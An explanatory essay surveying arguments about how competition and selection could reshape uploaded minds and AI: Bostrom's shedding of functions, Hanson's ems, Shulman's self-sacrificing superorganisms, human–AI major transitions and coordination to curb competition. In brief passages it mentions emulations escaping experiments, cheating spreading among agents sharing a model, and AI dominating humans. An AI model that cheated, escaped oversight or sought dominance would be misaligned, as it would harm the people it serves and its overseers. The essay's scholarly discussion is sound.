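In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered the smallest unit, a single function. He imagined an economy of uploaded minds that can copy and alter themselves. Such a mind could rent a module that does arithmetic better than it can, another to put its thoughts into words, and eventually one to manage its affairs. Minds that insisted on doing everything themselves, like people who grow their own vegetables for pleasure, would get less done for the same money and gradually fall behind.

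In the end, the economy might consist entirely of modules trading with one another, perhaps none of them conscious. It could keep growing and inventing with nobody to enjoy the results. Bostrom acknowledged that the most efficient grouping of functions might resemble a human mind, but he saw no strong reason to expect this.

Suppose that enjoying music takes up 10 per cent of a mind's computing power and earns nothing. A mind without it needs only 0.9 times as much computing power, so the same budget runs 1.11 times as many copies. If each round's earnings pay for the next round's copies, the ratio of minds without the function to minds with it grows by a factor of 1.11 per round. Starting from 1 per cent of the population, a ratio of 1 to 99, the minds without it make up half the population after ln 99 ÷ ln 1.11, or about 44 rounds.

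| Share of computing power the function uses | Copies for the same budget | Rounds from 1% to half |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | 458 |
| 10% | 1.11 | 44 |
| 25% | 1.33 | 16 |
| 50% | 2 | 7 |

The calculation assumes free competition, no rule against dropping the function, and no buyer or owner who values it. If the enjoyment of music made each copy more than 11 per cent more productive, the full minds would win instead. The function must also be separable from the useful ones. In human brains, perception seems easier to separate than planning and self-control. Nobody knows whether consciousness takes any computing power of its own. If it comes with useful functions and takes none, dropping it would bring no advantage.

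Today's models show a mild form of this shedding. On Hugging Face, descendants tend to support fewer languages than the models they came from, because developers adapt them to narrower jobs. But companies also keep selling general models that converse, write code and control robots, so keeping functions together is evidently still commercially worthwhile.

### Wages in a world of copied people

The economist Robin Hanson thinks minds would stay whole, at least for a time. *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) describes an economy of brain emulations, which he calls ems. He argues that people would still understand complex brains too poorly to rearrange them usefully, beyond a limited set of tweaks, so the copies would be recognisable people.

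Hanson expects competition among copies to push wages down to little more than the cost of running one. In an interview with Gizmodo, he broke the wage into three parts: the cost of the hardware, the cost of training divided by the number of trained copies, and whatever extra it takes to get two productive emulations to compete for the job. Suppose hardware costs $1 an hour, training costs $100,000 and each copy works for 1,000 hours. Training adds $10 an hour to the wage if ten copies share the cost, but only one cent if 10,000 do.

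According to *The Age of Em*, scans of a thousand people and a thousand useful tweaks would be enough to bring nearly all wages to within about a factor of four of the hardware cost. Most wages would go to copies of the thousand most productive people, about one in eight million people alive today. Hanson expects these people to be as exceptional as Olympic champions and to work perhaps twelve hours a day.

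This selection would be fast, but it would be more like sorting existing people than evolving new kinds of mind. Once copies of the thousand best workers had filled the economy, exact copying could add nothing more, and further progress would depend on training and small changes to the copies.

The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2016), argues that selection would produce different emulations from those Hanson predicts. Hanson bases his predictions on how people usually behave, although he expects only a tiny, hand-picked group to be copied. Caplan asks why employers would not choose the most robot-like people, humble workaholics who serve without complaint. His objection is strong if employers control the copying, since that is controlled breeding and breeders favour docility. If emulations decide whether to copy themselves, those most eager to multiply will spread, docile or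 not.

Hanson is cautious about the forecast. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) quotes him as expecting the analysis to usefully inform at least 30 per cent of future situations if his main assumptions hold, and at least 10 per cent whether or not they hold. One assumption is that emulations will arrive before other AI can do most human work. That looks doubtful now that trained models do a growing share of office work and emulation has not progressed beyond small animals.

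Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* applies the argument about wages to any AI that can replace human workers, not only to emulations. Technological progress might support wages for a while, but in the long run investment can add machines without adding land. If this argument holds, copied workers need not resemble people at all, and little in the economy would protect the functions that Bostrom feared losing.

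### Groups of copies that act as one

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, asks what would happen if some emulations did not mind being deleted after finishing a job. He calls a group of related emulations a superorganism if its members are willing to sacrifice themselves for its shared aims.

Such a group could save an emulation's state throughout the day and find the moment when it worked best. For each short task, the group would start a fresh copy from that moment and delete it afterwards, so no copy would be tired or bored. Shulman estimates that this could multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. The group could also teach a million copies in different ways, keep the best and build the next generation from them. Emulations that valued their own survival would try to escape from such experiments.

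Some people might already accept these terms. Shulman cites a 2009 survey in which philosophers considered a machine that destroys a traveller's body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. More than a third thought or leaned towards thinking that the traveller survives, and slightly fewer thought that the traveller dies. Others might accept deletion for a cause, as a soldier accepts death, especially if another copy would carry on their life's projects.

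Selection among these groups would favour traits that it usually weeds out among people. Biologists explain sacrifice among relatives with Hamilton's rule, under which selection favours an act if r × b > c, where r is how closely the individual and its relatives are related, b is how many extra offspring the relatives have, and c is how many the individual loses. Suppose an individual loses one offspring by an act that gives its relatives 1.5 more. Selection works against this act between full siblings, where r is 0.5 and r × b is 0.75, but favours it between exact copies, where r is 1 and r × b is 1.5.

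Resetting copies to a saved state also removes nearly all the differences among them. In the Price equation, selection within the group then falls to zero, and only differences between groups matter. A copy that became selfish during the day could not pass on its selfishness, because the group would make the next day's copies from the saved file. Human groups lack this protection because their members differ, have their own children and may gain by cheating the rest.

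Shulman gives the example of a war in which the side that strikes first destroys its enemy but loses 90 per cent of its own population to retaliation. This would be a catastrophe for people, but a superorganism could regard it as an ordinary deletion followed by replacement. If its population doubled every three weeks, it would recover in about ten weeks. The threat of retaliation, which helps keep the peace among people, might therefore not deter such a group.

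In his reply, *Shulman On Superorgs* on Overcoming Bias, Hanson agrees that copies trained for the same job will find it easy to cooperate, but he sees no reason to expect this on the scale of a civilisation. In species and human organisations, values are shared more closely within a body or a team than across a whole nation. A group that keeps returning to a single saved mind also loses what its copies learn in different jobs, since there may be no way to merge the copies. The mind that is best on average may do each job worse than a specialist would.

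Hanson adds that property rights and contracts would secure most of the gains Shulman describes. An emulation could agree before its creation that its life will end when it can no longer pay for its hardware, and it could do so without being devoted to a group.

The disagreement is thus mainly about size and depends on whether copies can share what they learn. Trained models can do this more easily because developers can merge their weights or train a new model on the records of many copies. Shulman (2010), in *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, extended the argument to other intelligent software and compared the resulting groups to social insects.

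Chatbots already work partly in this way. A company runs many copies of one model and ends each conversation without changing the weights, and no copy has to consent. But the copies don't keep what they earn, and the company decides how many of them run, so these models are still products rather than a group that reproduces for its own ends. Shared weights also don't guarantee loyalty. In Vaid's experiments, a cheat spread easily among agents that ran on the same model, because whatever led one agent to cheat led the others to do so too.

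### What counts as a major transition

If a superorganism's members could reproduce only through the group's saved files, its formation would fit the idea of a major transition, a change after which formerly separate reproducers reproduce only as parts of a larger whole. John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry listed eight major transitions in 1995. According to *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, they defined these transitions mainly as changes in how living things store and transmit information, and treated the loss of separate reproduction as an additional feature. Critics objected that the list lacked unity. Language, for example, changed how information passes between people but did not make them parts of a higher-level individual.

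The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey uses the narrower meaning. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, he distinguishes changes in how information is handled from changes that create a new unit of selection. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* describes one proposal that tribes with distinct cultures became such units more than half a million years ago, and another that whole societies are slowly turning into crude organisms. Researchers would evidently have to agree on what counts as a higher-level individual before they could agree on whether AI is creating one.

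### Joining humans to machines

In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), Rainey and the ecologist Michael Hochberg argue that growing dependence could turn people and AI into a single individual that selection acts on as a whole. They compare this with the merger that gave complex cells their mitochondria. In their scenario, people would supply reproduction and energy, and AI would handle information.

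*Between Cooperation and Convergence* (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, 2025) lists early signs of humans joining with machines. AI already affects whom people meet as partners and which jobs they get. People train AI, which in turn changes how they behave, and they increasingly rely on it for memory and decisions. These signs show influence and dependence, but not joint reproduction. People have depended on farming for thousands of years, and it has affected who has children, but a farmer and a field have not become one individual.

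Rainey's later paper, *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), examines what joint reproduction would require. It covers transitions that begin inside a lineage, when something the lineage has produced becomes part of what parents pass to their offspring. Most such products never reach that stage. A duplicated gene remains part of the same organism, and a tool remains part of the surroundings. A few products become lineages that evolve independently, such as some cancers in dogs, Tasmanian devils and shellfish that spread from animal to animal. In experiments with microbes, mutant cells that at first exploited a group later became the group's means of reproduction.

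Rainey sees three routes by which AI might follow:

| Route | What it requires | What is missing today |
|---|---|---|
| AI persists without reproducing | people's success in reproducing comes to depend on it | reproduction of the human–AI pair |
| AI lineages reproduce and join with people | a lasting bond that aligns the interests of both | AI that reproduces independently, and ways to prevent conflict |
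| Children inherit AI from their parents | a reliable rule for passing it on | any such rule, and variation that follows family lines |

He places current language models on the first route, which changes the conditions of human evolution but creates no new individual. The third route is his clearest candidate. In his example, institutions give every child an AI system derived from the ones the child's parents used. This could work without AI entering human DNA, as long as a stable rule makes children's systems resemble their parents'.

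A problem for the third route is that models could change much faster than human generations. If developers replaced a model every two months, a family would go through 150 versions in a human generation of 25 years. A child could inherit the family's stored records and settings, but probably not the model itself. If most families also used the same few models, the human-machine pairs would differ mainly in those records and in the people. Selection on the pairs would then have little variation to act on, and it would move at the pace of human births.

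Companies could move much faster. Rainey suggests that AI could carry a firm's routines, training methods and accumulated knowledge into new places, where it would recruit staff and found a similar firm. This would answer part of Yudkowsky's argument that companies inherit too poorly to evolve. If AI let each new firm keep 95 per cent of its parent's distinctive traits instead of 50 per cent, 81 per cent would remain after four generations instead of about 6 per cent. Schönfeldt's *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations* also focuses on organisations that replicate, because it is unclear how people and AI lineages would otherwise be selected together.

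A fast-food chain already copies its manual into every branch, but head office opens the branches, so a successful branch does not start others. Firms would reproduce if a firm's AI started new firms that then did the same. Rainey expects such firms to hire and keep people according to how well they follow the AI's routines.

The parts of a new individual need not share control equally. The microbe that became the mitochondrion lost most of its genes and became a supplier of energy, while its partner gave rise to the nucleus. Rainey warns that people could end up in the mitochondrion's position, and that having created AI would not protect them. Hochberg is less worried. He points out that the parts also lost autonomy in earlier transitions, which led to more complex and stable forms of life. But greater complexity and stability in the whole need not benefit the people who become its parts.

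### One individual or one mind?

A human–AI pair could reproduce as a unit without thinking as one, just as many biological collectives are units of selection but have no mind. A person and a machine could also share their thinking without producing joint offspring. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, adds this distinction between reproducing and thinking as a unit to Rainey and Hochberg's account.

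Shi describes five levels of integration. At the first, a person uses AI as a tool and could give it up without changing any mental habits. At the second, AI organises information but the person still sets the goals and judges the results. At the third, the two develop lasting routines in which each responds to the other. At the fourth, they keep shared records, so their past interactions affect how they behave later. At the fifth, they maintain shared memories of events, which both can revise and which guide many kinds of thought. Shi considers the second common, the third emerging and the fourth possible with present agents, but finds no evidence of the fifth.

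Depending on a machine is not enough to show that a person's mind is integrated with it. A driver may be lost without a navigation system that remains entirely external to her mind. Shi would look for memories that persist between sessions, with the person and the AI each altering what the other remembers. If a woman corrected her AI's record of a holiday, and the AI's later reminders changed how she remembered that holiday and planned the next one, that would be evidence of integration. The evidence would be stronger if the memory also affected unrelated tasks and she could still reject the AI's version.

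This test is about what makes a shared mind, so selection could still act on human–AI firms that fail it. A firm could reproduce very successfully even if its staff understood little of what its AI did.

### Evolvable AI without people

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry take AI itself to be the possible evolutionary transition. In the statement from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Szathmáry warns of a transition in which evolvable AI replaces or at least dominates humans. Selection without people in charge of copying is missing today, although biologists and philosophers dispute how firmly people still control the copying.

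A program would not need anything close to a whole human mind to spread at people's expense. The same statement gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates the behaviour of mammals although it has no intelligence. A program with a few well-chosen functions might do something similar. This resembles Bostrom's scenario, except that the single function would be good at spreading instead of earning money.

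Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) accepts that AI systems can evolve but doubts that present trends amount to a major transition. Models are growing, their designs are changing how they process information, and agents work in teams, but similar changes happen on a smaller scale in ordinary evolution. In the article's view, a whole new realm of intelligent life would be a major transition, and so would a symbiosis in which people and machines evolve together.

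Under the broad definition, the first of these probably qualifies, because machines would store and transmit what they inherit in a new way. Under the narrow definition, evolvable AI would have to form wholes whose parts no longer reproduce separately, as in Shulman's groups. Replacing humanity would not be enough, since one group can replace another without forming a new level of individual, as mammals did when they took over many of the dinosaurs' roles.

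### Could anyone stop the competition?

All these scenarios assume that competition continues. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, calls the result an evolutionary future, in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. He uses farming as a precedent. Early farmers were worse fed and more often ill than hunter-gatherers, but their land supported more people, so they tended to win fights over land. Over thousands of years nearly everyone became a farmer, though nobody had decided that they should.

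Assadi names three conditions that could prevent a repetition. A world government could ban harmful practices that bring an advantage. Separate powers could agree to refrain from them and enforce the agreement. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that a community could ignore what its rivals did. If competition will decide the future when none of these conditions holds, the chance of an evolutionary future is at least the chance that all three fail. Someone who gives each condition a 40 per cent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones have failed, gets a minimum of 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22 per cent. To bring that minimum below 1 per cent, she would need to give each condition a chance of nearly 80 per cent.

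An authority could change what selection favours without forbidding selection outright. In the earlier example, a 10 per cent tax on the budgets of minds that dropped music would cancel their advantage, and a higher tax would reverse it. Bostrom recommended controlling fitness this way. He argued that under some conditions only a worldwide policy would work, because untaxed minds elsewhere would otherwise outgrow the taxed ones. Shulman makes the same point about national rules against self-sacrificing emulations. If an economy could double in weeks, a country without such rules might soon overpower the rest.

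Shulman also suggests how rivals could enforce an agreement. Each would contribute copies to joint inspection teams, which would work inside a program that everyone could examine. The copies could send only short, public messages, and regular resets to a saved state would keep them from taking secrets back to their own side. Although the ability to make loyal copies intensifies the competition, teams like this could eventually bind several powers into a single world authority, which would help end it.

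Hanson accepts that strong global coordination could limit copying, but he thinks it would need surveillance that is hard to manage. Shulman's inspectors might make that surveillance manageable, but Shulman acknowledges that an authority with one trusted copy to watch every resident could make a tyranny permanent as well as protect a democracy.

### Minds that keep their values

A mind can act to preserve what it values, whereas genes cannot resist being replaced. Assadi argues that advanced AI could hold a civilisation's values steady for a very long time. Human values change partly because people die and their successors disagree with them. AI systems need not age, they can correct errors in their own files, and anyone who notices that a system's goals have drifted can restore an earlier version. If humans had chosen those goals, that choice would determine their future.

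This protects well against drift within a lineage but much less against replacement from outside. Suppose minds that enjoy music hold 99 per cent of all computing power and copy themselves perfectly. They will never lose their love of music, but under free competition, minds without it will come to hold half of the computing power after 44 rounds. Hunter-gatherers who kept their way of life faced the same problem, because farmers could take their land even where they could not change their customs.

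Secure property would help the older minds more than perfect memory would. If nobody could take their computers or price them out of electricity, they could keep what they had while newcomers grew elsewhere. The older minds might still become a tiny minority if much remained unclaimed, as it would in space. Shulman and Assadi both worry that colonists who spent all their resources on expanding would overtake those who spent some on living well.

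Rapid technological change may also protect existing values for a while because, as Assadi observes, a practice may lose its advantage before it has spread everywhere. If each round in the example took a week, the minds without music would need ten months to reach half of the population, and a new invention could make music useful, or less demanding of resources, before then. He expects this protection to fade if technological progress eventually slows, because an advantageous practice would then have enough time to spread.
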